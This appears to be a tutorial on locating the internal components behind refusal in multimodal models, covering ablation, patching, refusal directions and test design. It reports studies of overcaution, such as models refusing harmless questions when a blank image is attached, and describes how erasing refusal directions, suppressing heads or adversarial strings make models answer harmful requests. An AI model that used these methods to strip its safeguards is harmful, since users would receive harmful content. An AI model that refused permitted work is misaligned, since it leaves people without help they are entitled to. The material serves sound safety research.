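# Mapping the components behind a safety behaviour in multimodal models: how to find them, test them and show the result to a customer

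## What a component map is and what it claims

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or audio as well as text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but a model that declines a typed request sometimes complies when the same words are spoken or come with an image. A component map describes which internal parts of the model are responsible for such behaviour. Researchers build these maps to find out why a safeguard fails, and a company that deploys the model may want to see one before it trusts a fix.

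The size of the problem depends on the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026). Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 90.7% of harmful requests in text alone and 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. In about half of the cases where the model went from refusing to complying, the answer referred to the image before complying. But five of the ten models declined more than 90% of the harmful requests whatever the image, and Qwen3-VL-2B declined least often when there was no image.

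An image can also make a model stricter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to every request they sent to four commercially hosted models. On three of them, the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound harmful rose by 23 to 51 percentage points. On the fourth it barely changed, and on two open models it fell. The effect of an image differs between models, so a map has to start from a change measured in the model being mapped.

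### From image to answer

Gemma-3-4B is a small open VLM from Google. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traced its internal computations. The model processes a photograph and a typed question about it in three stages. First, the encoder, a vision network called SigLIP, receives the photograph at 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into a grid of 64 by 64 patches and turns each of the 4,096 patches into a vector (a list of numbers). The connector (or projector) then reduces these to 256 vectors in the format that the language model uses. These vectors serve as 256 image tokens alongside the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. Finally, the language model processes both kinds of token together in 34 layers and produces a score for every token that could come next. In a model that takes speech, an audio encoder handles the first stage.

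Within the language model, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is 2,560 numbers long in Gemma-3-4B. Each layer reads from it and adds to it twice. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, then, leaving out some details such as normalisation, one layer of a text model computes

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Only the attention step moves information between positions. The MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. Information from the photograph must therefore pass through attention at some layer to get from the image tokens to the position where the answer begins. Since both steps only add to the stream, an experimenter can remove one term of the sum, or replace it with another, and let the rest of the model run.

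### The units a map can name

A component is any internal part on which an experimenter can intervene in this way. Whole layers qualify, but most maps use something finer.

Each attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, which differ in which positions they draw on and what they copy from them. Neurons are single numbers inside a layer. The term usually refers to units of the MLP, but Li and colleagues also count individual channels of the attention output, which gives about a million candidates per model. A direction is a line in the space of activations (the values inside the model on a given input). Researchers often find one by averaging the activations over each of two sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other.

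Researchers use learned features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder uses similar units but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP layer of Gemma-3-4B, allowing 48 units to be active at a time. These units are easier to interpret than neurons, but they introduce an approximation error into the map.

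The choice of unit affects which errors a map can make. A direction may depend slightly on each of thousands of neurons, so a search for individually important neurons could find almost none in a layer that matters a great deal.

### Intervening and reading out

Component maps rely mostly on two interventions, which a small example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a VLM refuses a typed request but complies when a picture comes with it. A convenient measure is the refusal margin, which is how far the model's scores for the first token of its answer favour refusal openers ("I cannot") over compliance openers ("Sure"). Say the margin is +3 for the typed request alone and −1 with the picture.

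The experimenter picks one attention head and, on the typed request, replaces its output with its average over many ordinary prompts. The margin falls from +3 to +1. This is called ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and measuring what changes. Next the experimenter runs the request with the picture, but replaces the head's output at the last position before the answer with its value from the typed run. The margin rises from −1 to +1, so a refusal is again the more likely opening. This is called activation patching, which means giving a component the value it had on a different input and measuring what changes. Patching this one head restores two of the four points by which the picture had lowered the margin.

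Li and colleagues replace the neuron's activation with its average over safe requests, which simulates its response to a safe input. They avoid zero because it can put the model in a state that no real input produces, causing damage that has nothing to do with safety.

Reading information out of a layer takes less work and proves less. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations. A good score shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it, and the probe may have picked up something else that goes with harm in the training examples, such as pictures of weapons. In text models, there can be a wide gap between the information present and what the model does with it. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, built a detector of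 harmful requests from a model's internal activations and tested it on sets that included jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past refusal. On one such set, the detector scored 0.976 out of 1 with Gemma-2B on macro-F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms. Classifying requests by whether the same model refused them scored 0.270. The activations therefore contained evidence of harm for many requests that the model went on to answer.

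### The refusal direction

The best-known component in this field is a direction found in text models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this across layers and token positions and kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on anything else. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction had little effect on other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went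 from 79.9 to 79.8, though its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 59.5.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and allow that it may represent harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found two signals in three text models. At the last token of the instruction, activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow, they group by whether the model declines. Zhao and colleagues also appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "no". Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in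 place.

More than one direction seems to control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched by optimisation instead of averaging and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found that erasing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. Several refusal directions still counted as independent under a stricter test, which requires that erasing one leave the expression of the others unchanged.

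Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, erasing any one of these directions undid at most 14.1% of the refusals in a common test pool, while erasing a direction drawn from all the categories together undid 81.1%. However, adding any of the 11 at sufficient strength made the model decline almost everything, so the addition test alone could hardly have distinguished them. Joad and colleagues attribute this similarity to a core of learned features that the directions share.

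### Five claims of rising strength

"These components are responsible for the refusal" can mean at least five things. They call for different experiments.

1. The component carries the information. A probe or a clear difference in activations, checked on inputs that played no part in finding it, is enough. Li and colleagues make this evidence more relevant by labelling each example by what the model did (declined or complied) as well as by whether the request was harmful.

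2. The behaviour needs the component. Here the experimenter ablates it and shows that the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, falls when one judges full answers. The same intervention on randomly chosen components of the same number and kind should do much less. In Llama-3-8B, Yin and colleagues suppressed a set of 21 attention heads and raised the success rate of harmful requests from about zero to 99.5%; with 21 random heads it reached 4.0%. Without such a comparison, a fall in refusals might only mean that the model is damaged.

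3. The component suffices for the behaviour. The strict test keeps the mapped components, replaces everything else with averages or with values from other inputs, and checks that the model still declines what it declined before. Arditi and colleagues call their direction sufficient on easier terms, since they added it to a model that was otherwise intact and all the machinery that turns the direction into a refusal was still running.

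4. The attack works through the component. It takes three observations to support this: the attack changes the component's values, putting the unattacked values back restores the refusal, and doing the same to random components does not. The fraction of the attack's effect that disappears is the mediated share. Suppressing a component and getting compliance is not enough, because that shows one way to defeat refusal and the attack may use another. Yin and colleagues are careful on this point. They describe the suppression of their heads as a sufficient path to compliance and do not claim that real attacks take only that path.

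5. Nothing important is missing. This is the hardest of the five, because models have spare parts. When an experimenter ablates one component, others may take over its work, which researchers call self-repair, and a component that stays quiet until then will not show up in a single search. Li and colleagues respond by silencing the safety neurons they have found and searching again, for three rounds. A map gains support when further rounds find little and when restoring the mapped components undoes nearly all of the attack's effect. Even so, the claim is a negative one about a very large space. Wollschläger and colleagues, after finding their cones, say that they cannot rule out other regions that mediate refusal.

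The claims are ordered roughly by how much they assert, but each does not necessarily include the one before it. The second and third are independent. An early layer that every computation passes through is necessary for refusal, as it is for arithmetic, but is far from sufficient to produce a refusal by itself. If two components can each produce a refusal alone, both are sufficient and neither is necessary.

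### A list and a circuit

All five claims can apply to a bare list of components. Describing a circuit is a stronger claim because it includes how the components connect, meaning which components read what others write, and in what order, on the way to the output. Yang and colleagues describe a circuit as an abstract graph of the computation that explains the model's output on a given input, with features of similar function merged into one node.

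An experimenter can test the connections in a map. Suppose the map lists an attention head and an MLP neuron in a later layer. If the head acts through the neuron, changing the head will change the neuron's value, and holding the neuron fixed will block at least part of the head's effect on refusal. If each acts on the output separately, holding the neuron fixed won't change the head's effect. Ablating the head and the neuron one at a time could give the same results in both cases. Automated methods such as ACDC look for circuits by scoring connections and pruning those that contribute least.

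Arditi and colleagues traced part of a circuit in Qwen 1.8B, a small text model. They selected the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions, then appended a string optimised to defeat refusal. The heads' attention moved from the instruction to the string, and their contribution to the direction dropped sharply. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. These results link part of the input to a set of heads, and those heads to a direction, for one model and one string. The evidence for both links comes from measuring attention and contributions. A stronger test would restore the heads' original outputs with the string still in place and check whether the refusal returns.

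## Defining the exploited behaviour and building the test inputs

The exploited behaviour is the behaviour that an attack changes, in this case from refusal to compliance. Before looking inside the model, a researcher has to define this behaviour precisely enough for someone else to measure the same change. "Images jailbreak this model" is too vague to guide a search for components because it doesn't specify the requests, the images, the model version or who decides whether an answer counts as compliance.

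### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. A researcher has 200 harmful requests that a VLM should refuse. The researcher sends each request under several image conditions without changing its wording. The model's weights, the system message (standing instructions that come before the user's request), the method for picking each next token and the maximum answer length also stay the same. A judge, usually another language model, reads each full answer and labels it as a refusal or not.

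| Condition (invented case) | Requests refused, of 200 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 184 | 92% |
| Blank image | 176 | 88% |
| Attack image | 80 | 40% |

Attack images lower the refusal rate by 52 points compared with text alone, but a blank image lowers it by 4. That leaves 48 points attributable to the content of the attack images, which a component map should explain. Without the blank-image condition, the researcher might attribute the attack's effect to a component that only responds to the presence of image tokens.

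A gap of 48 points means that at least 96 requests went from refusal with the blank image to compliance with the attack image. The number could be higher, because any requests that moved the other way would reduce the gap. The requests that went from refusal to compliance are the natural ones to use for activation patching, since their text is identical and the outcome differs. To identify them, the researcher needs to keep the outcome of every request as well as the overall rates.

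A fourth condition uses an irrelevant image, such as a holiday photograph, to test whether the blank image represents images in general. If holiday photographs lowered the refusal rate to 70%, 18 of the 48 points would come from ordinary picture content rather than the attack.

The starting rate of 92% matters too, because a model that rarely refuses has little refusal behaviour to localise. Li and colleagues found no neurons behind the refusal of harmful images in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but the model declined only 5.7% of the requests in that test, so the result is no evidence that such neurons are absent. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) required a model to decline at least 70% of harmful spoken requests and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. The second requirement excludes models that decline nearly everything, whose refusals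 are little evidence of a response to harm. Three of the five models that Foo and Lee mapped passed both requirements. They dropped a sixth before mapping because it refused almost nothing. The exact 70% threshold is a convention, and one of the two models that failed had declined 68%.

### What a blank image can do

The blank image causes a drop of only 4 points in the invented case, far less than the largest effects that Zhang and colleagues measured. They used sets of 100 requests and sent each request once without an image and once with a plain white canvas. The canvas was always the same, so it could carry no information about any particular request. They compared each request's two outcomes using McNemar's test, which considers only the requests whose outcome changed. They ran both conditions in the same batch because the hosted models' answers varied between runs even at temperature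 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

The table gives rates without an image, then with the blank one, for the four hosted models and one open model, pixtral-12b.

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
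| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| pixtral-12b | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

The three hosted models that became stricter also answered fewer harmful requests, though GPT-4o mini's fall of five could be due to chance. On pixtral-12b, the same canvas loosened safety by 33 points, with 37 requests flipping towards harm and 4 away from it. A second open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, loosened by 39 points. Anyone who compared attack images only with typed requests on pixtral-12b could mistake the effect of a white rectangle for an effect of the attack.

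The choice of blank image can also affect refusal rates. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black canvas raised refusals of the sensitive-sounding questions by 22 points more than a white one of the same size. On Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging the canvas from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side added 16 points. None of these changes had much effect on GPT-4o mini. The safest control is therefore a blank image with the same dimensions as the attack image, and preferably more than one.

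The text around the request needs the same care. With no image attached, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of the sensitive-sounding questions. A system message telling it to respond to the request's text raised this to 24%, and adding a remark about a nonexistent attached file raised it to 40%. The effect of a blank image can also depend on how the request is worded. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in four disguised forms for Qwen3-VL-8B, the white canvas lowered the attack's success on three of them and seemed to raise it on the fourth. If an attack changes the wording as well as adding an image, the blank-image condition should use the attack's wording.

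These differences limit which models a map can be reused for. Across three successive generations of Qwen models, the canvas raised refusals of the same harmless questions by 8, 1 and 28 points, and only the last change was statistically clear. Zhang and colleagues ran the newest of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same software as pixtral-12b, another open model, yet the canvas made Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and pixtral-12b more permissive. A company that updates its model therefore has to measure the behaviour again before reusing an old map. Running the same weights on a different host is less of a worry. Gemma-3-12B's rates on a commercial host were within 3 points of those on the researchers' own server, although the canvas had little effect on that model in the first place.

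### Matching harmful and harmless requests

Harmless requests show whether an image makes the model refuse everything. Researchers also compare them with harmful requests to compute directions and select neurons. For this comparison, the two sets should differ only in harmfulness. Otherwise, a component that separates them may be responding to topic or phrasing.

Foo and Lee paired each of 588 harmful requests with a harmless one from the same field. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. This matched the topics but not the phrasing, because the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones were ordinary commands. Their main effect shrank by about three quarters when the harmless prompts were worded naturally, so the phrasing needs to match as well.

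The categories of harm need planning too. Zhang and colleagues found that their first 100 sensitive-sounding questions covered only deception and harassment, because they had taken them from the top of a benchmark file sorted by category. They drew a new sample of 30 questions from each of ten categories and repeated the test on three hosted models. Refusals rose in all 30 comparisons, 26 of them clearly, so the finding held across a range of harms that the original sample had not covered.

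The final test should use whole categories of requests that were kept out of the data used to find the components. Foo and Lee computed their direction without four of their 14 categories (drugs, cyber, biological and chemical, and fraud), then measured its effect on those four. A test that holds out only a few requests from every category is easier to pass, since a component that tracks drugs or fraud as subjects would do well on new requests about them. Li and colleagues cross eight image conditions with three types of query.

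### Refusals for lack of visual evidence

A VLM can also decline because the picture does not contain the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images. The questions were harmless. Some rested on a false premise, some were too vague, and others asked for context or opinions that no picture could provide. With no added instruction, InternVL3-2B declined 13.9% of them, InternVL3-8B 26.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 34.7%. A judge sorted the refusals by the reason the model gave. None cited safety, between 62% and 71% cited a problem with the evidence or the question, and the rest gave no clear reason.

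Suresh and colleagues then added an instruction to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. When the instruction came before the question, InternVL3-2B's refusal rate rose by 13.2 points, but only 12 of its 900 answers cited safety. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall refusal rate fell by just 1.6 points, even though the model newly refused 6.3% of the questions and newly answered 7.9%.

Refusals of this kind have internal components of their own, or at least share some with safety refusals. Suresh and colleagues computed a direction from questions that a model had declined and questions that it had answered. Adding this direction raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points, depending on the model and the instruction, while new refusals that cited safety made up at most 1.1% of the questions. If a model refuses some items in a harmful test set because it can't make out the picture, a search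 for components that distinguish refusals from compliance could add components for poor visibility to the map.

However, the reason a model gives is not conclusive. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that VLMs under a safety instruction withheld answers the image supported, and that suppressing refusal-related activations recovered many of those answers. A harmless question about the same picture can help separate the two cases. If the model answers it correctly, it could probably see what it needed.

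### Harm that only the combination creates

In some requests neither the image nor the text is harmful. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a fire with a question from someone who is freezing and wants the warmest spot to put their hands. Recommending the fire would be dangerous. On a benchmark of such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe answers to 26.3% before any extra safety training, and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 13.2%.

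The four conditions of the invented case do not work here, because the typed question alone is harmless and the model should answer it. Lee and colleagues instead use a two-by-two design, in which the image and the question each have a harmless replacement. If M is the refusal margin, the part due to the combination is

M(fire, hands) − M(fire, other question) − M(other image, hands) + M(other image, other question)

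With invented margins of 3, −2, −1.5 and −2.5, this comes to 4. The subtraction removes the separate contributions of the image and the question, assuming they are additive. A map built on the first cell alone might pick out components that respond to any picture of a fire.

The judge should also assess whether answers to these requests are safe, not whether they are refusals. A good answer to the freezing person suggests a heater or a warm blanket, which is safe but isn't a refusal. A safety score describes only the answers to the tested inputs. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,400 examples and reached 69.5% safe answers, compared with about 60% for a much longer training procedure. They argue that scores like these cannot show how firmly either method built safety into the model.

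As in text models, recognising the danger may be separate from acting on it. In their fine-tuned models, Lee and colleagues found several directions that separated dangerous combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly. But erasing most of them reduced safe answers no more than erasing random directions did, and the erasures with the largest effects often garbled the answers.

### Full answers and first tokens

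Garbled answers are one reason to ask a judge for more than a yes or no. *INSEP* (2026) describes a judge that labels whether each reply refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. A separate model scores harm. With these labels, a researcher can tell compliance from nonsense and from a vague reply that avoids the subject.

Judging full answers is slow and misses changes in the model's inclination that are too small to alter the answer. Forcing each answer into one category also hides mixed cases. Suresh and colleagues found that, after some kinds of additional training, up to a third of answers contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. Judges also have biases. Zhang and colleagues rescored their results with other judges and the effects held, but all the judges were language models, and the comparison with human labels covered only about 50 answers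 per condition.

Searching an answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" is faster than using a judge, but it can mislead after an intervention. When Li and colleagues ablated safety neurons, the drop in refusals measured by the judge was between 0.09 and 1.88 times the drop measured by phrase matching, depending on the model. Where the ratio was low, the models had mostly stopped using the stock phrases but often still refused in other words.

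First-token scoring does not need an answer at all. Foo and Lee compute the refusal margin as

G(x) = log Σ exp(z_t) over refusal openers − log Σ exp(z_t) over compliance openers

where z_t is the model's score for token t as the first token of its answer to input x. The refusal openers include "I" and "Sorry", and the compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses a similar score for VLMs but compares the refusal openers with all other tokens. Either score takes one pass through the model and registers small shifts, which makes it practical to test thousands of components.

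The openers have to suit the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" for Llama-3.1-8B but both "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B, which often begins a refusal with "As a language model". In both models, these tokens open most refusals and almost no compliant answers.

Even a well-chosen set of opening phrases misses some refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 37% of the refusals missed by a detector of standard openings began by deflecting the request, 26% by pushing back against it and 25% with an explicit refusal in unusual words. In another 31 cases, the refusal came after the answer had begun to comply, typically after about 22 tokens. An answer can also begin with "Sure" and then contain nothing harmful.

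Foo and Lee checked the sign of their margin against full-answer labels for 180 outputs of one audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The sign matched the label for 81% of all outputs and 97% of those with a margin beyond 3 in either direction, but for only 70% of outputs produced under ablation, where margins were close to zero. First-token scoring was therefore least reliable on the outputs that an ablation experiment depends on. In the invented case, the researcher could use the margin to screen components, but would need judgements of full answers, including those produced under ablation, to claim that a component accounts for any of the 48 points.

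## Finding the stage that matters: encoder, connector or language model

A search for the components behind a refusal usually starts with large parts of the model, because there are too many small parts to test one at a time. Testing each of 34 layers and a connector on the 200 requests in the invented case takes 7,000 passes through the model. Testing a million neurons individually would take 200 million passes, and if 5% of the neurons passed a loose test by chance, that would leave 50,000 false leads.

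The way developers build these models also suggests where to divide them. Most attach an encoder and a connector to a language model that has already had safety training on text. When the combined model refuses a request made in speech or an image, the refusal could depend on something in the encoder or connector, or the language model could be applying what it learned from text. Foo and Lee tried to distinguish these possibilities in audio models.

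### Removing a direction at each stage

Their method fits a direction at each stage, removes it, and measures how far the refusal margin falls. To fit the direction, the researcher records the activation at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, for a set of harmful and a set of harmless requests. If μ_H and μ_B are the average activations on the two sets at some layer, the direction is

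r = (μ_H − μ_B) / ‖μ_H − μ_B‖

where dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1. The connector has no position where the answer begins, so there Foo and Lee averaged over all the audio frames of a clip before taking the difference.

Removing the direction from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along r:

x⊥ = x − (x·r) r

Foo and Lee then stretch x⊥ back to the original length of x, so that later layers don't receive an unusually small vector. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 0) has x·r = 3, so removing the direction leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has length 4. Stretching this to length 5 gives (4, −3), which still has no component along r.

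The researcher repeats this in a separate run for each layer, removing that layer's own direction at every token position. As a control, the researcher removes random directions in the same way. Arditi and colleagues instead removed a single direction from all layers at once, which tests whether the direction matters but can't show at which layer.

### Results on Qwen2.5-Omni

The main model in the study, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has 28 language-model layers. Its average margin on the held-out harmful clips was 6.85 before any intervention.

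| What Foo and Lee removed in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| One direction at the connector | −0.013 |
| A 16-dimensional subspace at the connector | −0.14 |
| One direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| One direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| One direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| One direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| One direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at every site. The effect of the fitted direction peaks at layer 17 and is still about half as large at layer 26, so the table shows an effect across a broad band of layers, with no single critical layer.

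The audio pathway matters a good deal despite the small number at the connector, as it must when the request arrives only as sound. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's whole output to zero in a check on 16 clips, the margin fell by 4.7. The connector test covered only one direction and one subspace, both built from activations averaged over time, so it could have missed a safety signal confined to a few audio frames or spread over many dimensions.

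They also removed a direction inside the encoder and found no effect, but they discount this result because only 2–3% of the edit would have remained after the normalisation and averaging at the end of the encoder. So little of it reached the language model that the test could not have detected an effect.

Two further tests at layer 16 make it more likely that the direction itself is responsible. Foo and Lee first removed the direction, then restored only each prompt's original position along it. This recovered 95% of the lost margin, while doing the same with a random direction recovered none. They also added the direction to harmless requests, which raised their margin by 7.24.

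### What the layer-16 number depends on

Part of the −7.10 comes from the templated wording of the harmless prompts. With naturally worded harmless prompts, removal at layer 16 changed the margin by only −1.79. Removal at layer 8 still had almost no effect (−0.03), so the wording affected the size of the effect much more than the order of the layers.

Foo and Lee also used a stricter control than random directions, and the result was less clear. They fitted directions between two groups of harmless prompts. These directions have the same structure as the real one but contain no contrast in harm. Across eight such splits, removing the direction moved the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The largest change is about the size of the −1.79 from the more natural prompts, though the designs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. With two other synthetic voices, harmless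 prompts that sound harmful also gave changes of about −2.9, compared with roughly −7 for harmful prompts. For these reasons, Foo and Lee call the direction refusal-linked and do not claim that it represents harm.

The evidence that the direction comes from the language model is stronger. The same prompts were typed into the language model, bypassing the encoder and connector, and a direction was fitted to the typed versions. Removing this text-fitted direction while the model processed speech reproduced 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech-fitted direction. On typed prompts, removing the speech-fitted direction reproduced only 0.73 of the text-fitted direction's effect. The two directions overlap heavily but are not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 would mean that they coincide.

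All of the clips were synthetic voices reading text word for word, so the model may form something like a transcript internally and then treat it as it would a typed request. On 47 clips with reworded requests, the effect was 75% as large as with the original wording, so shared wording can't explain all of the transfer. Nobody has yet tested the transfer on recordings of human speakers, or on attacks that depend on tone or background sound, which a transcript would leave out.

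### From the margin to the answer

The other four models show the same contrast between stages. Removing the fitted direction at the connector changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, +0.40 in Ultravox and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5. The largest changes occurred in the middle or later layers of the language model, in all three language-model families. DeSTA2.5 can be expected to behave like a text model because its developers froze the language model's weights while adding speech, and because it also receives a written transcript of the audio.

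| Model | Margin before removal | Change in margin at a language-model layer | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is less reliable than the rest because Foo and Lee fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 prompts. In the other four models, margin changes of similar size led to very different behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Omni, three-quarters of the refusals turned into harmful answers, while in DeSTA2.5 none did.

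Starting margins probably explain some of this. Subtracting 7.69 from Ultravox's margin of 13.12 leaves it well on the side of refusal, and DeSTA2.5 would also stay above zero. But the two columns come from separate runs, and the same subtraction puts Voxtral further below zero than Qwen2.5-Omni, even though fewer of Voxtral's refusals flipped.

### Dependence and computation

At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a harmful clip almost always lies further along the fitted direction than a harmless one. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful clip ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.997 at every language-model layer tested. The templated wording of the harmless prompts probably made the two sets easier to tell apart. A probe would have given a researcher no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 8, but removing the direction at layer 8 had about one-seventieth of the effect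 of removing it at layer 16.

Removing a direction at layer 16 deletes everything that the layers up to that point have written along it in the residual stream, so the result also doesn't show that Qwen2.5-Omni computes its refusal at layer 16. If layers 9 to 15 each wrote a little along the direction and layers 18 to 24 read the total, removal would have its largest effect between the two groups, at a layer that neither wrote nor read it.

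Removing the direction at an early layer has the opposite problem, because later layers can write it back from information still in the stream. Foo and Lee tested this by removing the directions of layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, which is 85% of the layer-16 effect in the same run. Self-repair, in which later layers make up for the loss at a single layer, would explain this result, but the group included layer 15, which has a large effect by itself, so the test is inconclusive. Foo and Lee therefore claim to have found where the margin depends on the direction, and leave open where the model computes refusal.

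### Text directions applied to images

Images raise a complication that did not show up in the speech experiments. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took refusal directions from typed prompts only and used them to strengthen refusal of images. They worked from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, keeping the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then asked VLMs to caption safe and unsafe pictures while changing the activation h at one layer to

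h + α (h·d) d

where d is the text direction and α sets the strength. An activation that already points towards refusal moves further that way, and one that points away from it moves further away.

In most layers, this made the models decline unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to pictures to some extent. But the models also refused many safe pictures. At one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the model declined to caption 96.4% of the safe pictures.

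The cause was an activation component that images share regardless of their content. At the position where the answer begins, activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With invented numbers, suppose that the presence of an image adds 8 along this direction, unsafe content adds another 2 and safe content subtracts 2. The total is 10 for the unsafe image and 6 for the safe one. Both are positive, so the formula pushes the model towards refusal for either image.

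D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by re-centring. They averaged the activations over randomly coloured images, which have almost no content, and subtracted that average from every activation before measuring its position along the direction. In the invented example, the totals become 2 and −2. Their full method then pushes only activations whose position is positive, at one layer chosen using text data. With this method, Molmo2-8B declined 68.1% of unsafe pictures and 7.3% of safe ones. Without re-centring, it declined 97.1% and 99.2%. InternVL3.5-8B declined 63.9% of safe pictures without re-centring and 10.3% with it, while its refusals of unsafe ones hardly changed. Averaging over eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as averaging over 128.

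These safe pictures also show that an activation's position along a refusal direction is weak evidence that the model will refuse. In Gemma-3-4B, their raw activations lay far towards refusal, but without intervention the model captioned virtually all of the pictures. A stage search therefore needs the blank-image condition as a baseline for activations as well as for refusal rates. Removing a refusal direction from an image run also removes whatever the mere presence of an image contributes along that direction. Setting the position along the direction to its average on blank images, instead of to zero, preserves that contribution.

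The re-centred direction also raised refusal rates on videos paired with innocent-sounding requests, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5-8B. Even LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had refused just 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, gained 28 points in refusal rate on unsafe pictures. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misjudge answers after an intervention. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the intervention also lowered the score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

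This is weaker evidence about which stage matters than Foo and Lee's. If strengthening a direction produces refusals, the language model can still respond to its text direction when an image is present. That doesn't show that the language model caused the original failure to refuse. If the encoder represented a dangerous picture poorly, a strong enough push towards refusal at a later stage could hide the fault.

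### Written words and the CLIP encoder

One well-studied failure lies in the encoder. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and many VLMs use its vision half as their encoder. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a short caption for each possible class. If someone writes "goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. No language model takes part in the decision, so the fault must be in CLIP, and the next step is to find which parts are responsible.

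CLIP's vision network collects information about the whole picture in one extra token, which is used for classification. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first trained probes on this token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. The attention steps added information about the word and the MLPs tended to reduce it, which narrowed the search to attention heads.

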